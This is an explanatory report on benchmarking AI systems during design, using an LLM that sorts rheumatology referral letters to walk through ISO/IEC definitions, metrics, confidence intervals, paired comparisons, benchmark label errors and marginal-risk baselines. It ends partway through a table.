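# Benchmarking AI systems against reference standards during design, and its limits as a risk assessment

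## What does it mean to benchmark an AI system while it is being designed?

Benchmarking an AI system means running it on a standard test and comparing its score with a reference point, such as the score of a rival system, an earlier version, or people who do the same work. Developers do this throughout the design process, before anyone relies on the system, because such tests are quick and easy to repeat. Companies and governments also rely partly on the scores when they decide whether to release a model, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence on advanced AI that draws on more than a hundred experts.

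When a hospital clinic receives referral letters from general practitioners, someone has to read each one and decide how long the patient can wait. In rheumatology, the branch of medicine that deals with joint and autoimmune disease, some letters describe giant cell arteritis, an inflammation of the arteries that can cause blindness, while others describe worn joints that can safely wait for months. Senior doctors usually read the letters, which takes them away from patients. Roberts (2026), in *Automating the triage of rheumatology outpatient referrals*, asked whether large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, could sort the letters well enough to take over the task.

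An Australian rheumatologist wrote twenty fictional referral letters modelled on real ones. Four rheumatologists independently sorted them into five categories, from "Emergency" (seen within a day) to "Routine" (within twelve months). They then agreed on the correct category for each letter, accepting either of two neighbouring categories for eight of them. Roberts gave each letter to 23 models three times and counted a model as correct on a letter if it matched the consensus at least twice. The best models got 18 of the 20 right.

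A score of 18 out of 20 looks respectable next to the level of agreement among doctors. Before they conferred, the four doctors had all chosen the same category for only half of the letters, and earlier studies of human triage found that clinicians disagreed on about a third of cases. The comparison is loose because no separate group of doctors took the test alongside the models, and the models had two acceptable answers on eight letters. Some models also rated letters as less urgent than the doctors had, an error that can harm patients by making them wait longer. Roberts concluded that the approach is technically feasible but needs a trial on consecutive real referrals before any clinical use.

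### Two meanings of "benchmark"

People who write standards and people who build models would point to different parts of that exercise as the benchmark. *Overview of differentiated benchmarking of AI system quality characteristics* (TR 42106), a technical report that the standards bodies ISO and IEC published in July 2026, defines a benchmark as a "reference point against which comparisons can be made". Benchmarking is comparing things with one another, or with such a point, to evaluate a characteristic. For an AI system, that means a quality characteristic, such as reliability or usability. On this definition, the clinic's benchmark is the level of agreement among human doctors, or another figure the hospital chooses as its standard for the models. The wording comes from an older standard for comparing the performance of IT projects. The drafters chose it after searching ISO's terminology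 database and narrowing the 76 results to fourteen definitions, according to ISO/IEC's committee draft of the *Overview* (2024).

In machine learning, the benchmark is the test itself. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, describes it as a standardised suite of curated datasets, specific tasks and predefined success metrics. A metric is the rule for turning answers into a number. To a model builder, then, the benchmark in Roberts's experiment consists of the twenty letters with their agreed answers, the task of choosing one of five categories, and the count of letters on which a model matched the consensus at least twice. This usage is so entrenched that even the 2024 ISO/IEC text uses the phrase "benchmark datasets" for collections such as ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs.

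From here on, "benchmark" has its machine-learning meaning of a standard test, made up of tasks, data and a scoring rule, for comparing AI systems. "Benchmarking" means running a system on a benchmark and comparing the result with a reference point. The reference point, which ISO/IEC calls the benchmark, may be an earlier version, a rival, human performance or a value that a law or contract requires. The four doctors' consensus is a reference standard, meaning the best available determination of the right answer for each letter. Each of the system's answers is marked against the reference standard, and the total score is then judged against the reference point.

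Keeping the test separate from the reference point is useful in practice. ISO/IEC gives the example of software that estimates people's disposable income. A company might use the estimates to choose which advertisements to show, and a bank might use them to decide on housing loans. Both could run their software on the same test, but an error rate that the advertiser would accept may be far too high for the bank.

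### Models, systems and the place where they work

A model is the trained component, the program that takes in a letter and puts out a category. A system is the model together with its instructions, tools, interface and safeguards. Roberts tested the same models twice, first with a short instruction and then with a longer one that set out Australian expectations about urgency and named typical conditions for most of the categories. With the short instruction, larger models tended to do better. With the longer one, model size was no longer linked to accuracy, and the variance in accuracy between models fell to about a fifth of what it had been. Since only the instructions had changed, a score applies to a particular combination of model and instructions, and a hospital cannot assume that its own system will match a vendor's figure for the model alone.

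A working system would also contain parts that the twenty letters did not test. Roberts recommends that any deployed version lean towards the more urgent category, that clinicians review the most urgent cases, and that the clinic continually audit how often letters are placed too low in the queue. These measures could make the whole system safer than the model's score suggests, but the score would be the same if they worked badly.

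The design phase runs from setting the intended use to the decision to release, before real users depend on the system. For a company that trains its own model, it includes collecting data, training the model and assembling the finished product. A hospital that rents a model begins its own design phase long after the maker has finished training, and that phase consists of choosing a model, writing its instructions and deciding who checks the output. The maker's benchmark scores come from the earlier design phase, when the maker may not have had referral letters in mind.

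The deployment setting is the actual users, inputs, organisation and surrounding technology the system works with. Here that means the general practitioners who write the letters, the staff who act on the category, the booking software, and the number of appointments the clinic has available. Bengio and colleagues use "deployment environment" in much the same way, to mean a system's use case and its technical and institutional context.

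A test is only informative if its cases are new to the model, since a model that has trained on them may score well from memory. Developers therefore keep some of their data, called held-out test data, out of training and use it only for the test. *Systematic literature review and narrative synthesis* (Fung, Abdalla and colleagues, 2026) reviews ten studies of automated referral sorting. In one of them, from an Irish radiology service, the researchers followed the usual practice, training on 300 of 375 letters and testing on the other 75. A hospital that rents a model cannot do this because it has no control over what the maker trained on. Writing fresh letters helps, though Roberts could not rule out that some models had been trained on similar published cases. An outside body can also keep the test data. In July 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology launched a programme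 to test models that developers volunteer, using data the developers never see (NIST, 2026).

### What developers want from the score

Benchmarking during design is most commonly used to choose components. Under the longer instruction, Roberts found that models that cost more to run were not systematically more accurate, so a clinic could reasonably shortlist cheaper ones. With only twenty letters, one letter changes a score by five percentage points, so small differences between candidates mean little.

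Developers also use benchmarks to catch regressions, which are losses of performance that come with a change. When a vendor replaces a model or staff reword the instructions, rerunning the same test can reveal that something has stopped working. The results are comparable only if the scoring stays the same. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, advises evaluators to keep scoring criteria and graders the same across models, versions and dates. It allows the instructions to differ between models when the aim is to find each model's best performance.

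A benchmark can also serve as a target. In a primer for journalists and policymakers, Aspen Digital points out that teams use benchmarks earlier than most other evaluations, when they define a project's goals. Its example is a benchmark for predicting the structure of proteins, which inspired the AI system AlphaFold. A clinic might set a more modest target, such as never sorting an emergency letter below "Urgent". Finally, developers now commonly publish their pre-release test results, including benchmark scores, in a "model card" or "system card" that also describes how they trained the model and what its limits are.

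Most of these purposes do not require the score to forecast anything exactly. The test can identify the better of two models if it ranks them as they would rank at the clinic, and it can reveal a regression if the score falls when the system gets worse. Estimating how many patients will wait too long requires much more from the same twenty letters.

### Benchmarks among the methods of risk analysis

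That last question is about risk, which is the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity. Bengio and colleagues describe risk analysis and evaluation as determining how much risk a model or system carries and comparing that level with set criteria. Benchmarks are one of the fourteen example methods they list.

Four of the fourteen involve running the AI and observing its behaviour: benchmarks, model evaluations, red-teaming and field-testing. Probabilistic risk assessment, system safety analysis and the bowtie method trace how a failure would lead to harm. The bowtie method uses a diagram to show where controls could prevent a mishap or limit its consequences. Audits review a model's performance or an organisation's compliance with rules, impact assessments estimate the effects on people, and the Delphi method pools expert judgement through a series of questionnaires. Risk matrices,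 risk thresholds and risk tolerance help an organisation rank its risks and decide how much risk to accept. The remaining entry is the safety case.

In red-teaming, a group of people or another automated system plays the adversary and adapts its attempts to the system being tested, instead of using a fixed set of tasks as in benchmarking. A red team testing the referral sorter might hide the one alarming symptom in a page of minor complaints. Failing to find a problem does not show that the risk is low. Bengio and colleagues note that such searches often miss bugs, especially when the team has little access or time.

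Field-testing means trying the system in a real operating environment. The clinic would run it on the letters it actually receives, with the staff who would have to work with it. A safety case is an argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a particular context. A benchmark score can be one piece of that evidence.

Bodies that write guidance on automated benchmarks give them a fairly modest role. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduced a draft guide in January 2026, says that such tests cannot meet every evaluation objective and recommends them particularly to organisations short of time, expertise or resources. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science considers them especially valuable as a baseline or screening tool, alongside periodic human review.

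### From a score to a risk

A hospital manager who treats a score of 18 out of 20 as a reason to let the system sort real letters is making two inferences, and either can be wrong even if the other is right.

The first goes from the score to behaviour in use, and assumes that the system will do about as well on the clinic's own letters as it did on the invented ones. This holds only if the test measures skill at triage rather than something that resembles it (construct validity), and if the real letters don't differ too much from the test letters (a difference called distribution shift). Researchers in this field have seldom checked this assumption. Of the ten studies that Fung and colleagues found in a search up to February 2024, only two tested their models on newly collected cases as well as on old records. Eight had only reached the prototype stage. One, from Chile, had deployed its model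 in a hospital, where staff could use it to correct human misclassifications.

The second inference is from the system's behaviour to its risk. Suppose the system really does misplace one letter in ten at the clinic. If those letters come from people with worn joints whom the clinic then sees too early, it uses some appointments badly. If they come from people with giant cell arteritis who join a three-month queue, some of them may go blind. The accuracy is 90 per cent either way. To tell the two situations apart, we need to know how often each kind of letter arrives, who might notice a mistake, and what a delay does to the patient. None of this is in the test data. The ISO/IEC drafters likewise say of software in general that the context of use holds considerable information about the possible hazards, and that quality standards have tended to neglect it.

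Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" to mean that benchmark results alone cannot reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the real world. A score might still carry over to one clinic but not another, and combined with the right local evidence, it might support a reasonable estimate of harm.

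## How is a design-phase benchmark carried out, step by step?

Suppose a rheumatology clinic uses an AI system to sort its referral letters and wants to know whether a newer one should replace it. The steps in this example follow published guidance, chiefly from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. NIST's draft guide divides the same work into three stages: choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. The clinic makes most of the choices that determine what the score can mean before it runs the new system.

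### The intended use and the quality to measure

The clinic describes the system's purpose in enough detail to test, since "sorting referrals" would be too vague. It writes that the system will place each new letter from a general practitioner in one of five urgency categories, that a nurse will book appointments from the category alone, and that a doctor will read every letter the system marks as an emergency. From this description, the testers can see that missing an emergency is worse than raising a false alarm, because a doctor will soon catch a false alarm, while a real emergency marked "Routine" goes into the queue with nobody checking it.

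The clinic then decides which quality to measure. The ISO/IEC quality model for AI includes functional suitability (roughly, whether the system does its job correctly), reliability, usability, security and maintainability. In the final draft of TR 42106, from December 2025, ISO/IEC observed that existing metrics mainly measure functional suitability and appear to omit several of the other qualities. A clinic that counts only correct answers also omits other qualities, and it should say so. NIST's *Measure*, part of the playbook for its AI Risk Management Framework, recommends that organisations document the risks they will not measure and explain why.

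The Network asks evaluators to define precisely what they are measuring and to state what falls outside that definition. The clinic decides to measure how well the system's categories for typed letters in English agree with those that three rheumatologists choose together. The definition excludes handwritten letters and whether nurses understand the output.

### Metrics and the weights inside them

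The simplest metric is accuracy:

accuracy = correct answers ÷ all answers

On a test of 500 letters, the new system gets 460 right, so its accuracy is 92 per cent. Suppose that 25 of the letters describe real emergencies, and that the system marks 33 letters as emergencies, 22 of them rightly. Those 22 are true positives. The eleven false alarms are false positives, and the three emergencies it missed are false negatives. Two more metrics follow:

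precision = true positives ÷ (true positives + false positives) = 22 ÷ 33 = 67 per cent

recall = true positives ÷ (true positives + false negatives) = 22 ÷ 25 = 88 per cent

Precision is the share of alarms that were right, and recall is the share of emergencies that the system caught. The clinic cares most about recall, and accuracy is a poor guide to it. A system could miss all 25 emergencies and still be 92 per cent accurate if it made only 15 other mistakes.

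Healthcare developers often combine precision and recall in the F1 score, their harmonic mean, which here is 0.76. ISO/IEC objects that using such measures assumes there are enough clinicians to act on whatever the system flags. If the clinic's doctor has time to read only ten flagged letters a day, precision among the ten letters the system ranks most urgent would be more useful.

Systems that find objects in pictures need a more elaborate metric. A detector draws a box around each object it finds, names the object's class, such as "pedestrian", and attaches a confidence. A detection counts as correct if the class is right and the box overlaps the true one by enough. The evaluator lists all the detections of one class from the most to the least confident and works out precision and recall after each. Average precision (AP) adds up the precision values, each multiplied by the rise in recall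 at that point:

AP = Σ (Rₖ − Rₖ₋₁) × Pₖ

where Pₖ and Rₖ are precision and recall after the first k detections. Say the test pictures contain three pedestrians, and the detector's four detections, in order of confidence, are right, wrong, right and right. Each correct detection raises recall by a third, and precision at those moments is 1, 2/3 and 3/4, so AP is (1 + 2/3 + 3/4) ÷ 3, or about 0.81. Mean average precision (mAP) is the plain average over the classes:

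mAP = (AP for class 1 + AP for class 2 + … + AP for class C) ÷ C

mAP can make a detector look more suitable than it is. ISO/IEC gives the example of a driverless car, for which failing to recognise a pedestrian at risk is much worse than failing to recognise a street sign. The formula gives every class the same weight, 1/C, however many examples of it the test contains and however serious a miss would be. A detector with an AP of 0.98 on signs and 0.70 on pedestrians has an mAP of 0.84 over the two classes. So does a detector with those figures reversed, although it is much better at recognising pedestrians.

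Every metric that reduces many answers to one number contains weights of this kind. Accuracy gives every letter the same weight, whether or not it describes an emergency. A designer can choose unequal weights and justify them, or report results for the important class separately and set a minimum score for it.

### The reference point and the pass mark

The clinic's reference point is its current system. The clinic will adopt the new system only if it is more accurate than the current one, is right on at least 90 per cent of letters, and catches at least 95 per cent of emergencies.

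The team has to write these rules down before it sees any results. Otherwise, a team that likes a system and has half a dozen metrics to choose from can nearly always find one on which the system does well. NIST therefore recommends recording which metrics the team considered but didn't use and why it chose the others, and defining acceptable limits on performance, including how errors are distributed. The Network considers preregistration best practice. In its version, the team documents, reviews and approves the experiments, and even a draft of the results report, before it starts setting up the model it will test.

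### The test letters

The Network suggests starting with a survey of public benchmarks. Evaluators should read some of the questions themselves, check what each benchmark is meant to measure, and discard any that are too easy or too hard to distinguish between the candidates. A public set of medical exam questions would let the clinic compare its results with published ones, but answering exam questions is a different task from reading referral letters, so the clinic decides to build its own set.

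The clinic takes consecutive letters from the past year and removes the names. Three rheumatologists label each letter independently, then settle their disagreements. Consecutive letters preserve the clinic's real mix of cases but include few emergencies. The clinic could collect extra emergency letters to measure recall better, but it should keep them in a separate set, because overall accuracy would no longer reflect the real mix if it included them.

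Some of the letters must be set aside for tuning the system. According to the Network, tuning instructions or settings on the same data that produce the final score is one of the most common and serious mistakes in this work. It recommends three sets with no items in common: two to five items for first experiments, a tuning set of 70 to 80 per cent, and an evaluation set of 20 to 30 per cent that nobody looks at until the tuning is over. The percentages are a rule of thumb, and the absolute size of each set usually matters more, so a clinic with 650 letters could reasonably tune on 150 and keep 500 for the final test.

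### Fixing the system and running it

The clinic now freezes everything that could affect the answers. This includes the exact model version, the instructions, the safeguards and the harness, which is the software that feeds the model its letters and collects its answers. It also includes settings such as "reasoning effort", which controls how much the model works through a problem before answering, and "temperature", which controls how much chance affects its choice of words. The clinic also keeps the same supplier, because two companies can serve the same model with materially different capabilities, for instance if one compresses it to save money.

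The testers first do a small trial run and read the answers, looking for refusals, misread instructions and categories that the software failed to recognise. Grading is easy to automate when each answer is one of five categories. If the system wrote free text, the clinic might use another language model as the grader, and would then have to compare a sample of the grades with human judgements.

One full run is not enough to show how a system behaves, because the system can answer the same letter differently from run to run. With random sampling, one model's scores on two runs can differ by more than the reported gap between two models, according to *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing evaluation results. Setting the temperature to zero does not entirely remove the variation, because a supplier's computers may process requests in different batches.

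Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, shows how much repetition helps. The uncertainty in a score has two parts, one from which questions happen to be in the test and one from chance in the answers. If each question gets K answers and the evaluator averages them:

variance of the score = (variance between questions + average variance of answers ÷ K) ÷ number of questions

Repeating each question reduces only the variance that comes from the model's answers differing between runs, so a clinic with too few letters cannot make up for the shortage by running each one a hundred times. In Miller's example, where answers are scored right or wrong and questions are spread evenly from very hard to very easy, collecting two answers per question instead of one cuts the total variance by a third, and collecting four cuts it by half. No number of repeats can cut it by more than two-thirds in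 that example.

Miller also advises against lowering the temperature just to get steadier scores. At temperature zero, a model always picks its likelier answer. If it used to get a true-or-false question right 60 per cent of the time, it now always gets it right, and if it used to get one right 40 per cent of the time, it now always gets it wrong. Its answers to each question no longer vary, but its average scores differ more from question to question. In one of Miller's examples, this triples the part of the variance that repeating the questions cannot reduce. The clinic would also be testing a system that behaves differently from the one it means to use.

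How testers combine the repeats changes what they are measuring. Counting a letter as correct when at least two of three answers are right suits a system that reads each letter three times and takes a vote. For a system that reads each letter once, the average over the runs is the better measure. Consistency is also worth measuring separately. In NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published in February 2026, a group of language models averaged roughly 83 per cent on two sets of tasks, reading simple tables and judging whether arguments were logically valid. When asked the same question again, the models changed their answers more on the logic tasks than on the tables, and these changes accounted for more of the variation in the logic results.

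### How precise is 92 per cent?

To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that each system gives one recorded answer to each of the 500 letters. The new system's 92 per cent is an exact description of what happened in that run. The clinic wants to know about the letters that will arrive next year, so it treats its 500 as a random sample from a much larger collection of similar letters. The standard error measures how far a score would typically stray from the true value if the clinic drew many such samples. For right-or-wrong scores, Miller gives it as:

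standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n) = √(0.92 × 0.08 ÷ 500) = 0.0121

or about 1.2 percentage points. The 95 per cent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, which is 2.4 points, so it runs from 89.6 to 94.4 per cent. If the clinic repeated the whole exercise many times with fresh letters, about 95 in 100 such intervals would contain the true accuracy.

NIST distinguishes two things that a score of 92 per cent might mean. "Benchmark accuracy" is performance on the fixed set of questions in the test, and "generalized accuracy" is performance on the wider set of similar questions. The interval for generalized accuracy is wider because a different sample of questions would have given a different score. NIST tested 22 language models on three benchmarks and found that two models may differ clearly in benchmark accuracy without differing clearly in generalized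 accuracy. A team comparing systems only on these particular letters can use the narrower interval. The clinic is interested in future letters, so it needs the wider interval, though even this covers only letters like those in the test.

The formula also assumes that the letters are independent of one another. If they came from 100 practices, five from each, and all five from a practice always passed or failed together because of its house style, the clinic would in effect have only 100 letters. The interval would then widen to between 86.7 and 97.3 per cent. Real cases are less extreme, but the effect can be large. Miller found that allowing for shared passages tripled the standard error for DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. Repeated answers to the same letter are not independent either. Three runs over 500 letters yield 1,500 answers, but using n = 1,500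 in the formula gives an interval that is too narrow.

Mistakes like these seem to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that typical evaluation pipelines produce standard errors that are 40 to 60 per cent too small.

Recall for emergencies is much less certain than the overall score because it is based on only 25 letters. The simple formula works badly with so few cases, and its upper limit here would be above 100 per cent. The Wilson interval, which is more reliable for small samples, runs from about 70 to 96 per cent.

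### Comparing the two systems on the same letters

The old system got 445 of the 500 letters right, or 89 per cent, so the new one is ahead by three points. The obvious way to test that lead is to combine the two standard errors, 1.21 points for the new system and 1.40 for the old:

unpaired standard error = √(1.21² + 1.40²) = 1.85 points

The 95 per cent interval for the difference then runs from −0.6 to 6.6 points. It includes zero, so on this calculation the clinic cannot tell whether the new system is better.

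But both systems read the same letters, and this calculation does not use that information. Many letters are easy for both systems and a few are too hard for both, so only the letters on which they disagree can show which is better.

| | Old system right | Old system wrong |
|---|---|---|
| New system right | 425 | 35 |
| New system wrong | 20 | 20 |

A paired comparison gives each letter a score of +1 if only the new system was right, −1 if only the old one was, and 0 otherwise. The average is (35 − 20) ÷ 500 = 0.03, the same three points as before. The variance of these scores is the average of their squares minus the square of their average:

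variance = 55 ÷ 500 − 0.03² = 0.1091

paired standard error = √(0.1091 ÷ 500) = 0.0148, or about 1.5 points

The interval now runs from 0.1 to 5.9 points and excludes zero. The lead hasn't changed, but the paired method removes the variation that comes from both systems being tested on the same easy or hard letters. Miller calls this gain in precision "free" because it needs no extra data. But it requires a record of each answer, which the clinic won't have if a vendor publishes only the total.

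The result is still close. If the two systems were equally good, each of the 55 letters that divide them would be as likely to favour one as the other. A split at least as uneven as 35 to 20 would then occur about 6 per cent of the time, just above the usual 5 per cent limit for statistical significance. A clinic whose rules said only "more accurate" could pick whichever statistical test gave the answer it preferred, so its plan should name the test in advance.

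It could also have worked out beforehand how many letters it needed. Miller's formula for a paired comparison, simplified here to one answer per letter, is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance of the differences ÷ (difference to detect)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5 per cent chance of seeing a difference when there is none, and the 0.84 to an 80 per cent chance of detecting one that exists. The evaluator estimates the variance from earlier tests. With the clinic's variance of 0.1091, detecting a difference of three points takes about 950 letters. With 500 letters, the clinic had only about an even chance of detecting it. Miller reaches a similar number, 969, from invented but realistic inputs, and suggests that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000 questions.

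Collecting more answers per question can also help when random variation in the model's answers is a large part of the noise. In an example from *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), averaging repeated runs on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, reduces the standard error of a paired comparison from about four points to one or two.

Miller's paper also compares two imaginary models, Galleon and Dreadnought. Dreadnought scores about three points higher on two of the three benchmarks, so it looks like the better choice. When the models are compared question by question, with an allowance for related questions, neither of those leads is distinguishable from noise, but Galleon's 2.5-point lead on the third benchmark is, and that benchmark has 5,000 questions.

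### Deciding and recording

The clinic then checks the results against its three rules. The new system is more accurate than the old one by the paired interval, though only just. Its score of 92 per cent is above the 90 per cent mark, but the lower end of that score's interval, 89.6, is below it, so whether the system passes the second rule depends on which number the rule referred to. It fails the third rule outright because it caught 88 per cent of the emergencies and the clinic required 95.

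By its own rules, then, the clinic should not adopt the new system, but the old one may not be safe either. If the old system caught even fewer emergencies, doctors may need to read every letter until the clinic finds something better. If the team studies the three missed emergencies and rewrites the instructions, it will need fresh letters for the next final test, because letters that have shaped the design are tuning data.

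If the clinic instead wanted a cheaper model that was no worse than the old one, it would have to fix the largest loss it could accept, say two points, and check that the whole interval for the difference stayed above −2. Merely failing to find a difference would prove little, since small tests often miss real differences. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* sets its limits in advance in this way. It also includes a null test, which compares two samples from the same model, so any difference found there comes from a fault in the test.

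Finally, the clinic records what it did. The Network recommends keeping every input and output, along with the model version, the supplier, the settings, the instructions and the exact version of the test code. Labels should separate trial runs from the final one, so that nobody can later report a lucky trial run as the final result. Miller suggests that the published summary give the number of questions and the standard error beside each score, and the paired difference when two systems are compared. NIST also recommends using a testing team separate from the developers.

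### Tests that grow with the potential for harm

These steps are a lot of work for a low-risk system, such as one that recommends films. TR 42106 covers "differentiated benchmarking", in which systems with more potential for harm undergo more demanding tests. These tests may cover more qualities or set stricter required values. ISO/IEC argued in the final draft that the burden on developers could then rise with the harm their systems might do, leaving room for innovation in less harmful systems.

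One way to do this is to sort systems into risk classes. ISO/IEC describes a five-class scheme from the German Data Ethics Commission. Systems in the lowest class need little more than correctness checks and some transparency, those in the fourth need independent audits and continuous monitoring, and those in the fifth are banned. ISO/IEC sees one weakness in how such schemes place systems on a single scale when risk can vary in several ways at once, and another in their reliance on estimates of likelihood, which people tend to set too low for rare events.

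ISO/IEC's alternative is "levels of specification". Each level has a table that sets out which standards to follow for each combination of a system quality and an action, such as evaluating the model or checking its data. ISO/IEC's 2024 committee draft includes a sample table for low-risk systems, in which only two of the eight actions have any standards listed. It has no table showing the extra requirements for high-risk systems.

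The same committee draft applies the existing frameworks to three cases, all of which also appear in the ISO/IEC edition published in July 2026. The first is a system that recommends training courses to employees. It uses the records of about 120,000 employees and a catalogue of about 5,000 courses, groups similar sequences of courses, and suggests courses from the groups that match an employee's history. Its developers tested it on past data by counting how many of its predicted courses employees had actually taken. They were also concerned that the training data might contain biases, and that a model nobody could interpret might cause stress by steering people towards the wrong courses.

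For these concerns, the drafters turned to ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for how organisations manage AI. It requires organisations to assess and document the system's effects on individuals and groups, but the drafters found no quantitative benchmark in it for doing so. As a possible benchmark, they suggest calculating precision separately for each group of employees. If women took six of every ten courses the system recommended to them and men took three, the company could set a limit on that gap. The German scheme would probably put the system in one of its two lowest classes, which require checks and perhaps a risk assessment but also supply no figures.

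The other two cases had the same result. For a customer-service chatbot that struggled with ambiguous questions, the committee draft notes the lack of a measure such as the average number of prompts a customer needs to recover from a misunderstanding. The draft places the third system, which proposed schedules of hospital care, in the fourth or even fifth German class. The management standard again offered no specific benchmark for how well the system adapts to different patients and hospitals. The draft concludes that current standards are necessary but not sufficient for differentiated benchmarking.

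An organisation therefore has to supply its own numbers, and more recent guidance doesn't change that. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft released in August, sets out a four-stage method for building a customised assessment from an organisation's own objectives. Under either approach, the rheumatology clinic would still have to decide for itself whether catching 95 per cent of emergencies is enough.

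## What do organisations compare a system against?

The clinic's new system was more accurate than the old one but caught fewer emergencies than the clinic required. If the clinic had compared it with a rival product or with its own doctors, the same 500 answers might have led to a different decision. Organisations commonly make five kinds of comparison: with correct answers, with an earlier version or existing practice, with competitors, with people, and with a required value.

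### Correct answers

Most of the other comparisons depend on a reference standard, because counting a system's or a doctor's mistakes requires knowing the right answer in each case. *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for makers of software that marks possible abnormalities on medical images, lists several ways to establish those answers. A developer can use a biopsy or laboratory test, a later scan or other follow-up examination, the output of another device, or the judgement of clinicians.

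A biopsy can settle whether a lump was cancer, but doctors take biopsies only from patients they already suspect of having it. Patients whose scans looked clear need later check-ups to confirm that they were healthy. Without those check-ups, the reference standard counts missed cancers as healthy tissue, and if the software finds one, it counts as a false positive. The FDA calls this "imperfect reference standard bias". Dropping the unconfirmed patients from the analysis doesn't solve the problem, because the remaining patients may differ from those the software will be used on.

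A panel has to decide how urgent a referral letter is, because no biopsy can show it. The clinic could wait to see which patients turned out to have giant cell arteritis, but whether someone with worn joints should wait three months or twelve is a matter of judgement. The FDA asks developers who use a panel to report how many clinicians took part, their qualifications, their instructions and how they settled disagreements. It also says that the clinicians who set the answers should not take part in the main test. Under that rule, the four rheumatologists who agreed the answers in Roberts's experiment could not also have served as the human comparison group.

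A high score shows that a system agrees with the reference standard. If the standard contains mistakes, they matter most when scores are near 100 per cent. Suppose that a share *e* of the answers in the key is wrong, that the system is truly right on a share *a* of the questions, whether or not the key is right, and that it never repeats the key's mistakes. Then:

measured score = a × (1 − e)

If 3 per cent of the answer key is wrong, a perfect system scores 97 per cent. A system that is right 97 per cent of the time scores about 94, so it seems to make twice as many mistakes as it does. A system that scores 99 per cent must share some of the key's wrong answers, perhaps because it learned from data with the same faults. For a system that scores 60 per cent, a three-point error either way would seldom change a decision.

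An error rate of 3 per cent in a test set's labels is realistic. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) estimated that an average of at least 3.3 per cent of labels were wrong across ten popular test sets. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) examined samples from fifteen older benchmarks on which leading models already did very well. They gave each question to several models, read every question that at least one model got wrong and, if it was flawed, corrected the answer or removed the question. On most of the fifteen benchmarks, flawed questions accounted for more than half of the models' apparent failures.

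The rest of the failures were real mistakes by the models. One question describes someone who stirs coffee with a pen and finds that "it" got full of ink, then asks whether "it" is the pen or the coffee. Most of the models that Vendrow and colleagues tested in early 2025 got this wrong. Developers had been retiring such benchmarks once models scored 90 or 95 per cent, assuming that only bad labels remained, so they had little reason to look for real mistakes. For a clinic that needs a system to be right nearly every time, those mistakes matter more than the questions the system answers correctly.

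Harder and newer benchmarks also contain errors, often on a larger scale. The research group Epoch AI runs FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted. In June 2026 it released an update that addressed errors in 42 per cent of the problems, according to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examined the five most accurate models on ImageNet-Hard, a collection of difficult photographs, and found that 42 to 48 per cent of their errors were on images that its checks flagged as mislabelled.

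In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists reviewed six physics benchmarks. On the three that draw on existing exercises and examinations, they traced 148 of 152 apparent failures to the benchmark or its grading software, and four to the model. In one case, a model gave the tension in a rope as P/(3√6), where P is a weight. The grading software gave it no marks, although the answer key's √6P/18 is equal. On CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 problems about the theory of solids and liquids, the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol rose from 61 to 87 per cent after the physicists corrected the materials.

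Corrections of this kind can push a score too high. For four of the six benchmarks, Ansari and colleagues reviewed only questions on which every attempt by GPT-5.6-Sol had been marked wrong. They could therefore find faults that lowered the model's score but not faults that raised it, such as an incorrect answer key that matched the model's wrong answer. The corrected scores also come from fewer questions, 116 instead of 202 on one benchmark. An organisation that wants an unbiased correction can recheck a random sample of all the answers, including those marked right.

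### An earlier version or existing practice

When an organisation already has a system, the obvious reference point is the one it uses now. If it runs both systems on the same test under the same conditions, a better score for the new one is good evidence that the change has not made performance worse on that kind of case. But the old system may have been poor, and a net improvement can hide new mistakes. The clinic's new system correctly sorted 35 letters that the old one had got wrong, but it missorted 20 that the old one had got right. Staff who have learned to watch for the old system's mistakes may not notice the new ones.

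Where no AI is in use, organisations compare the system with whatever people do without it. Developers of the most advanced models do this for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone to make a weapon or break into a computer network. They assess *marginal risk*, which *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) defines as a difference in risk relative to a baseline. Absolute risk is the total. If 10 attacks in 1,000 succeed without a model and 12 succeed with it, the marginal risk is 2 in 1,000 and the absolute risk is 12 in 1,000.

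Marginal risk is usually easier to estimate than overall risk. Catastrophes are rare, so there is little data on how likely they are overall, whereas a researcher can give one group of people a model and another group only a search engine, and compare how far each gets. European transport regulation has also used the idea of marginal risk, in a principle that a new system must be no more dangerous than existing ones. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) estimates the risk without AI by starting from how often comparable events have happened, adding case studies and incident reports, and having at least one specialist review each scenario.

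How much risk a system appears to add depends heavily on the baseline. A model that helps a novice write malicious software may add a great deal to what people could do in 2023 but almost nothing to what they can do with last year's models. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* calls the first baseline "pre-AI" and the second "post-AI", and found that developers were inconsistent in their safety policies about which one they meant.

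A baseline that moves with each release also lets small losses accumulate. Suppose a clinic starts with a system that catches 95 per cent of emergencies. Every year it switches to a cheaper system, and accepts the replacement if its catch rate is no more than two percentage points below the previous system's.

| System | Emergencies caught | Change from previous system | Change from original system |
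|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95% | | |
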